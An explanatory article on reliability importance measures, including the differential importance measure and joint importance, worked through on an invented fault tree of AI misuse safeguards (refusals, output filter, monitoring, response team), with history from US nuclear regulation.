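# Differential and joint importance measures: ranking AI safeguards that are changed together

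## Why is ranking safeguards one at a time not enough?

An importance measure is a score for how much one part of a system contributes to the risk that the whole system fails. Reliability engineers developed these measures for installations with many parts, and nuclear regulators have used them for decades. According to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, engineers use the scores to rank components coarsely, concentrate on the top contributors to failure, relax requirements for the lowest contributors, and decide where to look first when something breaks.

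Companies that run AI systems face a similar choice. A developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the model's output, watch accounts for signs of abuse and keep a team that acts on the warnings. Because money and staff are limited, the developer has to decide which of these safeguards to strengthen first. Scoring each safeguard seems like an obvious way to decide.

Most of the classical measures score the effect of changing one part while every other part stays the same, but real decisions seldom change only one part. A new model release can alter refusals and filtering on the same day, and a budget cut can shrink both the monitoring staff and the response team. Researchers have since developed measures for simultaneous changes, including the differential importance measure and joint importance. Working through the older measures on a small case shows why these are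 needed.

### Basic events, fault trees and cut sets

A risk model of this kind starts from basic events, which are the smallest failures the analyst chooses to represent, such as one safeguard failing. Each has its own probability. A fault tree is a diagram that connects these events to the harm at the top through AND and OR conditions. The output of an AND condition occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR condition occurs if at least one does. According to PTC's *Top Event Occurrence Logic*, a manual page for reliability software, a tree can combine hardware failures, software failures and human error, so one diagram can cover failures of a language model, a filter and a team of people.

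The following example and its probabilities are invented. Someone tries to misuse an AI model. The attempt causes harm if the model fails to refuse (event A, probability 0.2), the output filter misses the answer (event B, probability 0.1), and the last line of defence fails. This last line fails if account monitoring does not flag the user (event C, probability 0.3) or the response team does not act on the flag (event D, probability 0.4). The fault tree has an AND condition at the top, whose inputs are A, B, and an OR condition that joins C and D.

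A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the harm, but would not be if any one event were removed. Here there are two, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. The set of all four events is also enough, but it is not minimal, because the harm would still occur without C or without D.

If the failures are independent, meaning that no failure makes another more or less likely, the probabilities multiply. Write a, b, c and d for the four failure probabilities and Q for the risk per attempt:

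Q = ab(c + d − cd) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.0116

The bracket is the chance that monitoring or response fails. Subtracting cd avoids double-counting attempts on which both fail. About 12 misuse attempts in a thousand end in harm. Every number below assumes that the safeguards fail independently. This is a strong assumption, since a prompt clever enough to get past the model's refusals may also draw out text that the filter misses.

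Each probability appears in the formula only to the first power, so if three of the four stay fixed, the risk is a straight line in the fourth. The slope of that line gives the effect of changing one probability by any amount. Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, prove that the same holds for the large models that nuclear and space engineers use, and they call such functions multilinear. When two probabilities change together, the change in risk also includes a term proportional to the product of the two changes, which neither slope captures.

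### Four scores for a single event

The older literature mostly uses four importance measures, and *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) lists their formulas together. Here, p is the failure probability of the event being measured.

- Birnbaum importance, B = ∂Q/∂p, is the rate at which the risk changes when one basic event's probability changes and the others stay fixed.
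- Criticality importance, B × p / Q, is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the event's probability and divided by the total risk.
- Fussell-Vesely importance, FV = P(at least one cut set containing the event occurs) / Q, is the share of total risk that runs through cut sets containing the event.
- Risk achievement worth, RAW = Q(p = 1) / Q, is the risk with the event certain to occur, divided by the present risk.

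Each Birnbaum value is the slope of Q with respect to one safeguard's failure probability. For refusal it is b(c + d − cd), or 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058. For the filter it is a(c + d − cd) = 0.116, for monitoring ab(1 − d) = 0.012, and for the response team ab(1 − c) = 0.014. The monitoring value includes the factor (1 − d) because an extra flag helps only when the response team acts on it, which happens 60% of the time.

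| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Criticality | Fussell-Vesely | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model fails to refuse | 0.2 | 0.058 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| B: filter misses the output | 0.1 | 0.116 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| C: monitoring fails to flag | 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.72 |
| D: team fails to act | 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.72 |

The measures rank the safeguards differently. Birnbaum importance ranks the filter first because the model lets through twice as many attempts as the filter does, so the filter has more to catch. The score does not depend on the filter's own failure probability, which Borgonovo gives as a main criticism of the measure. Criticality importance includes this probability, but it ties refusals and filtering at 1 because every cut set contains both failures. Risk achievement worth separates those two but gives monitoring and response the same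 score, because if either is certain to fail, the last line of defence fails and the risk is 0.02.

Criticality and Fussell-Vesely importance give the same order here but different scores. The scores differ because of the attempts on which monitoring and response both fail. Fussell-Vesely importance counts those attempts toward both events, so its two scores add up to 1.21, more than the whole risk. Analysts can neglect such double failures in a nuclear model, where failure probabilities are usually tiny, but they are too common to neglect for AI safeguards that fail one time in five or one time in three.

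This is not a serious problem as long as the analyst knows what each score measures. An engineer who plans to change only one safeguard can calculate the effect from its Birnbaum value. For example, halving the refusal failure rate lowers a by 0.1, which reduces the risk by 0.058 × 0.1 = 0.0058, or exactly half of the total.

### What happens when two safeguards change

Halving the model's rate of failing to refuse removes 0.0058 of the risk, and so does halving the filter's miss rate. Halving both removes 0.0087, less than the 0.0116 we get by adding the two results. That sum is the entire risk, but some risk remains because the model still fails to refuse one attempt in ten and the filter still misses one output in twenty. For monitoring and response, adding the separate results underestimates the reduction. Halving c alone removes 0.0018 and halving d alone removes 0.0028, a total of 0.0046,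 but halving both removes 0.0052.

| Failure probabilities halved | Sum of the separate reductions | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0116 | 0.0087 |
| C and D | 0.0046 | 0.0052 |
| All four | 0.0162 | 0.0100 |

For all four safeguards the separate reductions add up to 0.0162, about 40% more than there is risk to remove.

Improving one safeguard can change the value of improving another. A filter only helps with attempts that the model doesn't refuse, so a better filter helps less when the model refuses more often. Halving the filter's miss rate reduces risk by 0.0058, but by only 0.0029 if the refusal failure rate has already been halved. Monitoring and response work in sequence, so improving one makes improving the other more valuable. Better monitoring reduces risk by 0.0018 with the present response team, and by 0.0024 with a team that fails to act only 20% of the time.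 Joint importance measures only this interaction, and its sign shows whether improving one safeguard makes improving the other more or less valuable.

The error changes direction when safeguards get worse. Doubling either the refusal failure rate or the filter's miss rate alone raises the risk by 0.0116. Doubling both quadruples the risk, an increase of 0.0348, which is 50% more than the 0.0232 obtained by adding the separate increases. Someone who checks two such safeguards separately and then relaxes both will underestimate the increase in risk.

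The other scores also fail to show what happens when two safeguards change together. Refusals have a risk achievement worth of 5 and the filter has 10. These scores multiply when both safeguards are certain to fail, raising the risk to 0.58, fifty times its present value. Monitoring and response each have 1.72, but the figure is still 1.72 when both are certain to fail, because the second failure adds nothing. Borgonovo gives corresponding rules for Fussell-Vesely importance. Events under the same AND condition each have the same score as their group, while the scores of events under the same OR condition add up to the group's score. (In the invented case they add up only roughly, because double failures are common.) An analyst who has the scores but not the tree cannot tell which rule to apply.

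### The objection of Cheok, Parry and Sherry

Nuclear engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. In the standard statement of it, the journal article *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (1998), Cheok, Parry and Sherry argued that "there is no simple relationship" between the importance of a single component and the importance of a group. They concluded that some commonly used measures do not realistically reflect how sensitive the overall risk is to changes in the probabilities.

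They also objected that importance measures usually take the failure probabilities as known, when a better estimate could change the ranking. In the invented case, if the filter missed 25% of harmful outputs instead of 10%, the Birnbaum value for refusals would rise to 0.145 and exceed the filter's, which would stay at 0.116.

Part of the article concerned what an analyst should count as a component. A pump can fail to start or fail while running, and a fault tree may hold a separate basic event for each. According to Borgonovo, Cheok and colleagues held that an assessment of the pump should group all the basic events for the affected failure modes. Assessing a single piece of equipment can therefore involve several basic events. The same is true of an output filter that can fail because it is offline, because it misreads a foreign language or because a user has encoded the text.

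The measures differ in how well they extend to groups. Risk achievement worth works for a group, but the analyst has to rerun the model with all the group's failures switched on. Birnbaum importance does not extend to groups, because a partial derivative measures the effect of changing one variable at a time. A derivative with respect to several variables captures only their interaction, not the effect of the group. In *Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees*, Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994) scored a group by its contribution to the gradient, the list of all the partial derivatives. This works for small changes but leaves out the products of changes, which matter when the changes are large.

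### Why regulators cared

The article's timing was connected to a change in US nuclear regulation. In July of the same year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, issued *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (1998) on how plant owners could use risk models to justify changes to the terms of their licences. The guide covered decisions that could affect equipment across a plant. For example, an owner might ask to relax special requirements for a whole category of equipment because every item in it ranked low.

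*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter of advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes cases where engineers used importance scores instead of calculating the risk itself. They sorted equipment into categories by importance and then decided which requirements each category needed, without quantifying how those requirements affected the frequency of core damage. In some applications, a component ranked high if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if either score passed a much higher threshold. Other applications used different thresholds, and some plant owners gave more weight to one measure than to the other. The committee wrote that nobody knew how these choices related to the actual risk. The first limitation it listed was that a group of components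 can be important even if none of its members is.

Suppose the developer in the invented case looked only at risk achievement worth and ignored any safeguard below 2. It would ignore both monitoring and response, which are at 1.72 each. Yet flawless monitoring and a flawless response team would together bring the risk to zero, while flawless monitoring alone would remove 31% of it and a flawless response team alone 48%.

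Ranking parts one at a time can also miss the importance of a system made of many small parts. In an appendix to the third revision of its guide, the NRC cites an industry handbook that suggested Fussell-Vesely cut-offs of 0.005 for a component and 0.05 for a system. Suppose a system has twenty parts, each with a score of 0.004, and the failure of any one disables the system. Every part falls below the component cut-off and is ranked as unimportant. If failures are rare, the scores add, so the system scores 0.08, well above the system cut-off. The NRC writes that single-event measures "could dismiss all the elements of a system or group" even though the whole is important. It adds that any component-level criteria should account for the increase in risk when all members of a category change at once.

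W. E. Vesely, one of the two people the Fussell-Vesely measure is named after, replied to Cheok and colleagues in the same volume of the journal. Borgonovo cites him for the point that risk achievement worth gives the importance of an existing condition, such as a component being down, and that a proper calculation has to reflect the other events and conditions that go with that state. If the monitoring system is offline for a week, 1.72 is the right multiplier for that week, provided that whatever took it offline has left the filter alone. The number doesn't show what happens if monitoring becomes slightly worse. Vesely's point is useful for reading the score correctly, but it does not help with ranking groups. *Response to ‘Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures’* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998), a single page, closed the exchange.

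The most direct remedy is to recalculate the risk for each change under discussion instead of relying on scores. The committee preferred this wherever it is possible, and the NRC calls it the most appropriate way to sort equipment. With four safeguards it takes a minute, but in larger models the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. Borgonovo and Smith point out that more than 20 inputs have over a million possible interactions, and industrial models have hundreds of inputs. Recalculating also requires knowing how much a relaxed requirement would raise a failure probability, which owners often could not say.

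Some plant owners dropped importance measures and used top event prevention analysis, which starts from combinations of working parts that are enough to prevent the harm. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, compared this method with conventional rankings and saw difficulties in interpreting classifications of components based on their scores. In the invented case, there are three such combinations: the model refuses, the filter catches the output, or monitoring and response both work. Monitoring alone is not enough, so a planner using this method cannot credit it without the response team. The method identifies sufficient combinations but does not show how much a partial improvement is worth.

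The remaining option was to score groups, but the NRC was wary of this. Nearly two decades after the first edition of its guide, it still wrote that there were "no widely accepted definitions" of importance for a system or group. In one of its examples, a plant has two parallel safety divisions. The plant can lose its protection when a support system fails in one division and the frontline equipment fails in the other, and a score based on the total failure of the support system would miss that combination. Single-event measures have stayed in use, and Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2024) write in *Development of Risk Importance Measures for Dynamic PRA Based on Risk Triplet* that these measures have proved practicable in nuclear regulation.

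The missing interactions matter less when the change is smaller. If the developer lowers the refusal failure rate and the filter's miss rate by 1% of their present values, the two Birnbaum predictions add up to 0.000232 and the actual reduction is 0.000231. The gap is half a percent, compared with a third for the halving.

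## How does the differential importance measure score several small changes together?

An analyst can add up the separate effects of small changes with little error. The differential importance measure (DIM) divides that sum into the share due to each change. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001) proposed it in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* for decisions that change several basic events at once or change a component's properties.

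Suppose each failure probability pᵢ changes by a small amount dpᵢ. Event i then contributes Bᵢ × dpᵢ to the change in risk, where Bᵢ is its Birnbaum importance. The contributions of all n events add up to the total, and the DIM of event i is its own contribution divided by that total:

DIMᵢ = Bᵢdpᵢ / (B₁dp₁ + B₂dp₂ + … + Bₙdpₙ)

Suppose the developer in the invented case lowers all four failure probabilities by one percentage point. Better refusals contribute 0.058 × 0.01 = 0.00058 to the reduction in risk, the filter 0.00116, monitoring 0.00012 and the response team 0.00014. The sum is 0.00200, so the filter's DIM is 0.00116 / 0.00200 = 0.58. A full recalculation gives a reduction of 0.00191, so the sum is about 5% too high even for this modest change.

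### Why group scores add up

To score a group, the analyst puts the contributions of all its members in the numerator. The denominator stays the same. For monitoring and response, this gives

DIM(C, D) = (0.00012 + 0.00014) / 0.00200 = 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13

The same step works for any number of events, so the DIM of a group is the sum of the DIMs of its events. Borgonovo and Apostolakis call this property additivity, and none of the four older measures has it. Once the DIM of each event is known, the DIM of any group can be found without running the risk model again. Unlike with Fussell-Vesely scores, it doesn't matter where the events sit in the fault tree. The group that contains every event scores 1, because its numerator equals the denominator.

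DIMs are shares, so they don't measure the size of the risk. Suppose the developer adds a human reviewer who stops 99% of the attempts that get past everything else. The risk falls from 0.0116 to 0.000116, and the Birnbaum values of the original four safeguards fall by the same factor. Their DIMs stay the same, provided that the reviewer's failure rate is not among the changes being scored.

### What the analyst has to assume about the changes

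The formula gives no scores until the analyst states how much each probability changes. Borgonovo uses two conventions, which he labels H1 and H2.

Under H1, every probability changes by the same absolute amount, as in the calculation above. That amount cancels out of the fraction, so each event's DIM is its Birnbaum importance divided by the sum of all the Birnbaum importances. The DIM therefore ranks events in the same order as Birnbaum importance does.

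Under H2, every probability changes by the same percentage of its present value. The percentage cancels out too, and each event's score is its Birnbaum importance times its probability, divided by the sum of these products over all events. This is criticality importance, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. Anyone who ranks safeguards by Birnbaum importance is therefore implicitly assuming equal absolute changes, and anyone who ranks them by criticality importance is assuming equal percentage changes.

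| Event | Birnbaum (B) | B × probability | DIM, equal absolute changes (H1) | DIM, equal percentage changes (H2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model fails to refuse | 0.058 | 0.0116 | 0.29 | 0.358 |
| B: filter misses the output | 0.116 | 0.0116 | 0.58 | 0.358 |
| C: monitoring fails to flag | 0.012 | 0.0036 | 0.06 | 0.111 |
| D: team fails to act | 0.014 | 0.0056 | 0.07 | 0.173 |
| C and D together | 0.026 | 0.0092 | 0.13 | 0.284 |
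| All four | 0.200 | 0.0324 | 1 | 1 |

The filter scores twice as high as refusals under H1 and the same as refusals under H2. Monitoring and response together account for 13% of the change in risk under H1 and 28% under H2. The scores differ because one percentage point is a tenth of the filter's failure probability but only a fortieth of the response team's, so H1 implies a much larger proportional improvement in the filter.

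Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners*, found a similar shift in a worked example. In their model a mission goes wrong if an initiating event occurs and two systems, A and B, both fail. Under H1 the initiating event scores 0.79, and System A scores seven times as high as System B. Under H2 the initiating event and System B each score 0.29, and System A scores only 0.41.

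A developer who has a plan should calculate the DIMs from the changes it expects that plan to make. H1 and H2 are substitutes for when the changes are unknown. Suppose the plan for the next quarter would lower the refusal failure rate by 1 percentage point, the filter's miss rate by 0.2 points, the monitoring failure rate by 3 points and the response failure rate by 2 points. The DIMs are then 0.40 for refusals, 0.25 for monitoring, 0.19 for response and 0.16 for the filter. The filter comes last, although it ranks first under H1 and ties for first under H2.

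The scores are harder to interpret when some safeguards improve while others get worse. Suppose the developer lowers the refusal failure rate by one point and, to avoid blocking harmless answers, lets the filter's miss rate rise by one point. The contributions are −0.00058 and +0.00116, so the risk rises by 0.00058 and the DIMs are −1 and 2. They still add up to 1, but they are no longer ordinary shares. If the refusal failure rate falls by two points instead, the two contributions cancel, so the denominator is zero and the DIM is undefined.

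### Calculating the DIM from the older scores

The standard risk software of 2002 did not calculate the DIM, so Stamatelatos and colleagues gave formulas for calculating it from the scores the software already produced.

One formula for the DIM uses risk achievement worth (RAW). Because the risk is a straight line in each probability, raising p to 1 increases the risk by B × (1 − p). Dividing RAW − 1 by 1 − p therefore gives the Birnbaum importance B divided by the present risk. This is 4 / 0.8 = 5 for refusals, 9 / 0.9 = 10 for the filter, 1.03 for monitoring and 1.21 for the response team. Dividing each figure by their sum, 17.24, gives the H1 scores of 0.29, 0.58, 0.06 and 0.07. Monitoring and response have the same RAW, but their DIMs differ because their present failure probabilities differ.

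The other formula calculates an event's DIM under H2 by dividing its Fussell-Vesely importance by the sum of the Fussell-Vesely importances of all events. Borgonovo concludes from this that the DIM under H2, criticality and Fussell-Vesely importance all rank events in the same order in risk models of this kind. The formula is exact only under the rare-event approximation, where the software adds the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores the chance that two of them occur together.

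Double failures are common in the invented case, so the formula's scores are only approximate: 0.31 each for refusals and the filter, 0.16 for monitoring and 0.22 for response. The order is right, but monitoring and response together get 0.38 when their true score is 0.28. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, recommend criticality importance for setting priorities. All three work for the company behind the RiskSpectrum software. They say the company plans to relabel its old Fussell-Vesely figure as "historical".

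### Group versions of the other measures

Birnbaum importance has no group version, and Borgonovo adds that criticality importance has none either, because it is a rescaled Birnbaum importance.

His appendix gives an example in which adding Birnbaum scores produces an impossible result. A component has three failure modes, any of which disables it, and the rare-event approximation puts its failure probability at the sum of the three modes' probabilities. Each mode then has a Birnbaum importance of 1, so adding the scores gives two modes a joint importance of 2. But in a model with independent failures, the Birnbaum importance is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The correct joint importance is the risk when both modes occur minus the risk when neither does, which equals 1 minus the probability of the third mode.

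In the invented case, the same comparison gives 0.58 for refusals and the filter. Their separate Birnbaum values add up to 0.174, which is too low. For monitoring and response, the comparison gives 0.020, and the separate values add up to 0.026, which is too high.

Whether criticality importance can score a group depends on how it is defined. Bäckström and colleagues define an event's criticality importance as the share of the risk that would disappear if the event could not happen. This equals the Birnbaum formula for a single event and also works for groups. The scores of monitoring and response add up to 0.79, but the pair scores 1. This version measures the effect of making safeguards perfect, which is a large change.

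Fussell-Vesely importance also has a group version, the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing at least one member of the group. The table compares this version and group risk achievement worth with the DIM.

| Pair | DIM (H1) | DIM (H2) | Group Fussell-Vesely | Group RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filter | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1 | 50.0 |
| Refusals and monitoring | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1 | 8.6 |
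| Refusals and response | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Filter and monitoring | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1 | 17.2 |
| Filter and response | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1 | 17.2 |
| Monitoring and response | 0.13 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.7 |

Every pair of safeguards has a group Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, because refusals and the filter appear in both cut sets, and each cut set contains either monitoring or response. This is accurate but doesn't help a developer choose a pair. Group risk achievement worth distinguishes most of the pairs, but it describes the complete failure of both safeguards. It also requires a new calculation for each group, and a model with twenty events has 190 pairs.

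To calculate the risk achievement worth of a whole component, the analyst may have to do more than assume that its basic events have occurred. Borgonovo cites a procedure by C. L. Smith, who recommends also assessing whether staff could recover the component and whether its failure changes other probabilities in the model. For example, if an AI company's monitoring system goes down, staff may start checking accounts by hand. The component's risk achievement worth can then differ from that of the group of basic events that represents it.

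### A test with twenty events

Borgonovo applied the DIM to scores from a nuclear plant model that Epstein and Rauzy had solved with two methods. The traditional method uses the rare-event approximation and drops cut sets with very small probabilities. The other uses binary decision diagrams, which represent the logic of the tree as a series of yes-or-no branches. Epstein and Rauzy say this second method gives more accurate results. Borgonovo took 20 of the more than 1,000 events and split them into even-numbered and odd-numbered groups.

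Under H2, the odd-numbered group was more important with both methods, by 0.58 to 0.42 with decision diagrams and by 0.57 to 0.43 with the traditional method. Under H1, the even-numbered group led by 0.51 to 0.49 with decision diagrams but trailed by 0.42 to 0.58 with the traditional method. Borgonovo concluded that the ranking can depend on the method used to solve the model.

These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Calculating the DIM under H1 from criticality scores requires the probability of each event. Epstein and Rauzy had not published those probabilities, so Borgonovo used fictitious ones, as he says in a footnote. He meant the exercise only to demonstrate the method.

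The October 2006 preprint also appears to contain an arithmetic error. The twenty H1 scores for the traditional method add up to 0.84 instead of 1, because the calculation divides them by the total for the decision diagrams. Dividing by the correct total puts the odd-numbered group ahead by only 0.503 to 0.497. The two methods still rank the groups in opposite orders, but the groups are nearly tied under both.

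Switching between H1 and H2 made a much bigger difference. With decision diagrams, the top event under H2 fell to seventh place under H1, and the event in fifteenth place rose to first. Borgonovo compared the two rankings using a correlation coefficient that gives extra weight to the top places and got −0.32, which indicates that the order tended to reverse. An event's H1 score is proportional to its criticality divided by its probability, so the rarest events gain most. The event that rose to first place had a fictitious probability 1/25 that of the event it displaced.

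### Parameters shared by several events

The inputs to a risk model can be probabilities, failure rates per hour, or the number of times per year that something goes wrong. Borgonovo points out that an analyst cannot compare the derivative for a yearly frequency with the one for a probability, because they have different units. H1 fails for the same reason, since a rate and a probability cannot meaningfully change by the same amount. The DIM still works under H2, because both can change by 1%.

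Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018), in *Which parameters are important?*, add that a component often has several parameters. For example, a common model of how long equipment lasts has a scale parameter, whose units involve time, and a shape parameter with no units. The derivatives for these two parameters have different units, so the analyst can't compare or combine them. The DIM has no units, so the analyst can add the parameters' scores to get the component's score.

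One parameter can also affect several events. In the NASA example, two devices of the same design share a failure rate. The events for their failures in standby have H2 scores of 0.089 and 0.071. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat the failure rate as a single parameter, which has a score of 0.160. Another event, with a score of 0.098, ranks above each of the two failures but below their shared failure rate. Ranking only the events would therefore understate the importance of the failure rate.

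The sum follows from the chain rule. Changing a parameter alters the probability of each event that depends on it, and the resulting effects on the risk add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the same staff run monitoring and response, and that a 1% increase in their workload raises the monitoring failure rate by 0.5% of its present value and the response failure rate by 1% of its present value. The risk increases by 0.0036 × 0.005 + 0.0056 × 0.01 = 0.000074. A 1% increase in the refusal failure rate adds 0.000116, as does a 1% increase in the filter's miss rate. With refusals, the filter and workload as the three parameters, the H2 scores are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24.

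Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth are harder to apply to parameters, so Borgonovo and Apostolakis had to extend both definitions before they could make the comparison. Risk achievement worth, for instance, assumes that an event is certain to occur, which has no equivalent for a workload or a failure rate.

Borgonovo uses the chain rule to show that the DIM of a component equals the sum of the DIMs of its basic events. This is true for any given set of changes, but under H1 the changes depend on how finely the analyst divides the model. Suppose the filter fails in three ways that never coincide: it is offline, it misreads a foreign language, or the user has encoded the text. Under H1, each of these probabilities falls by one percentage point, so the filter's miss rate falls by three and its score rises from 0.58 to 0.81. The H2 score stays at 0.358, since lowering each probability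 by 1% lowers their sum by 1%. An analyst who uses H1 can make a safeguard look more important just by describing it in more detail.

### What the DIM leaves out

The DIM is a first-order measure, so it uses only the present slopes and ignores the products of changes. It therefore gives the same H2 scores in the invented case for a 1% cut in all four failure probabilities as for a 50% cut. The sum of the separate effects is about 1% too high for the smaller cut and 62% too high for the larger one.

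This omission can matter even when choosing between two pairs of safeguards with identical scores. Suppose two systems each have two safeguards that fail half the time. In the first system, harm occurs only if both safeguards fail, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the second, harm occurs if either fails, so the risk is 0.75. All four safeguards have a Birnbaum importance of 0.5, and each has a DIM of 0.5 within its own system under both H1 and H2.

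If the developer halves both failure probabilities, the slopes predict that the risk will fall by 0.25 in both systems. It actually falls by 0.19 in the system where both safeguards have to fail and by 0.31 in the system where one failure is enough. The DIM is the same for both systems.

The differential importance measure (DIM) is additive, meaning that a group's score always equals the sum of its members' scores. It therefore cannot include an effect that exists only when two members change together. To capture that effect, an analyst has to either measure it separately, which is the purpose of joint importance, or use scores that no longer add up. *Reliability Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2022) covers both the DIM and total-order importance, which combines an event's Birnbaum importance with all of its interactions.

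## How does joint importance show whether two safeguards overlap or need each other?

Joint importance (J) measures the effect that the DIM cannot include. For two basic events with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is the mixed second derivative of the risk:

J₁₂ = ∂²Q / ∂p₁∂p₂

The derivative with respect to p₁ alone is the Birnbaum importance of event 1. J is therefore the rate at which that importance changes as p₂ changes. In the invented case, J is 0.58 for refusals and the filter. Halving the filter's miss rate lowers b by 0.05, so the Birnbaum importance of refusals falls by 0.58 × 0.05 = 0.029, from 0.058 to 0.029. For monitoring and the response team, J is −0.02. Halving the monitoring failure rate lowers c by 0.15, so the Birnbaum importance of the response team rises by 0.003, from 0.014 to 0.017.

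Hong and Lie (1993) introduced the measure in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network* for networks of links, where reliability is the chance that working links connect a source to a terminal. They assumed that links fail independently. Armstrong (1995) showed in *Joint reliability-importance of components* that the measure's sign has the same meaning without that assumption.

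### The four cases

Derivatives usually describe very small changes, but J can also be calculated by switching two events fully on and off. Suppose all other events keep their probabilities. Write Q₁₁ for the risk when both safeguards fail, Q₁₀ when only the first fails, Q₀₁ when only the second fails and Q₀₀ when neither fails. If the failures are independent, the total risk is the average of these four values, weighted by how often each case occurs:

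Q = p₁p₂Q₁₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)Q₁₀ + (1 − p₁)p₂Q₀₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)Q₀₀

Differentiating with respect to p₁ gives the Birnbaum importance of the first event:

B₁ = p₂(Q₁₁ − Q₀₁) + (1 − p₂)(Q₁₀ − Q₀₀)

The first bracket is the value of the first safeguard when the second has failed, and the second bracket is its value when the second is working. Differentiating again, this time with respect to p₂, leaves the difference between the two brackets:

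J₁₂ = Q₁₁ − Q₁₀ − Q₀₁ + Q₀₀

If the filter and monitoring both fail, harm follows whenever the model fails to refuse, so the risk is 0.2. If only the filter fails, harm also requires the response team to fail, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the filter works, the risk is zero whether or not monitoring works. J is therefore 0.2 − 0.08 − 0 + 0 = 0.12. A working filter lowers the risk by 0.2 when monitoring has failed and by 0.08 when monitoring works. Monitoring fails 30% of the time, so the filter's Birnbaum importance is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.116.

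For monitoring and response, the risk is 0.02 if either or both fail and zero if neither does. J is 0.02 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0 = −0.02.

### What the sign means

The sign of J is easiest to see in systems with only two safeguards. If harm occurs only when both fail, the safeguards are in parallel, the risk is p₁p₂, and J is +1. If either failure is enough to cause harm, they are in series, the risk is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, and J is −1.

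The DIM cannot distinguish these two systems when each safeguard fails half the time. It omits a term equal to J times the product of the two changes, where J is +1 for the parallel pair and −1 for the series pair, and the product is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Halving both failure probabilities therefore reduces the risk by 0.1875 for the parallel pair and 0.3125 for the series pair, instead of the predicted 0.25.

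When risk is written in failure probabilities, a positive J means the safeguards overlap, so improving one makes the other less valuable. A negative J means they need each other, so improving one makes the other more valuable.

Most papers use the opposite sign for J, because they differentiate the reliability, 1 − Q, with respect to the probabilities that the parts work. Switching from risk to reliability reverses the sign once, and switching each probability from failure to success reverses it again. Birnbaum importance involves only one probability, so the two reversals cancel, but J involves two, so there are three reversals and its sign changes.

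| System | J, risk in failure probabilities | J, reliability in success probabilities | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel: both must fail | +1 | −1 | overlapping |
| Series: one failure is enough | −1 | +1 | mutually dependent |

Terms for the sign of joint importance also vary, and Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017) list the common ones in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*. When joint importance is calculated from success probabilities, Armstrong calls a positive value synergy and a negative value diminishing returns. Hagstrom calls the corresponding pairs complements and substitutes.

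The same paper can use both conventions. In *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants*, Borgonovo first defines J in success probabilities and explains that a positive value means one component becomes more important when the other is perfectly reliable. Later he uses failure probabilities for a system that fails only if all three components fail. Every pair has a positive J, which he correctly takes to mean that the failures reinforce each other. His earlier explanation would be wrong here, because if one component were perfectly reliable, the system could not fail and the other two would have no importance.

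### Finding the sign from the fault tree

An analyst can sometimes find the sign of J without calculating its value, as Hong and Lie showed for certain networks. Suppose the failures in a fault tree are independent, every condition is an AND or an OR, and each basic event appears only once. Then J cannot be negative if the branches up from the two events first meet at an AND condition, and it cannot be positive if they first meet at an OR condition.

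In the invented tree, monitoring and response need each other because they meet at the OR condition. The other five pairs overlap because they meet at the AND condition at the top.

Parts more often need each other in systems where every stage has to work. In *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, Dewan and Jain derived formulas for chains of single parts and groups of redundant parts. Two parts in such a chain overlap only if they belong to the same redundant group. An AI company's incident process may be closer to this kind of system, since someone has to notice a problem, pass it on and act on it.

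### Why J does not measure the importance of a pair

J measures what is left of two events' combined effect after subtracting their separate effects. Borgonovo stresses that J does not measure the overall importance of the pair. For example, monitoring and response have the J closest to zero of all six pairs, yet making both perfect would remove the entire risk.

J also can't be used to compare pairs until it is multiplied by the changes in the two failure probabilities. The table shows the result of halving both failure probabilities in each pair. The third column is J times the two changes, and the fourth is the sum of the two separate reductions minus the third column.

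| Pair | J | J × both changes | Reduction from halving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filter | 0.58 | 0.0029 | 0.0087 |
| Refusals and monitoring | 0.06 | 0.0009 | 0.0067 |
| Refusals and response | 0.07 | 0.0014 | 0.0072 |
| Filter and monitoring | 0.12 | 0.0009 | 0.0067 |
| Filter and response | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 0.0072 |
| Monitoring and response | −0.02 | −0.0006 | 0.0052 |

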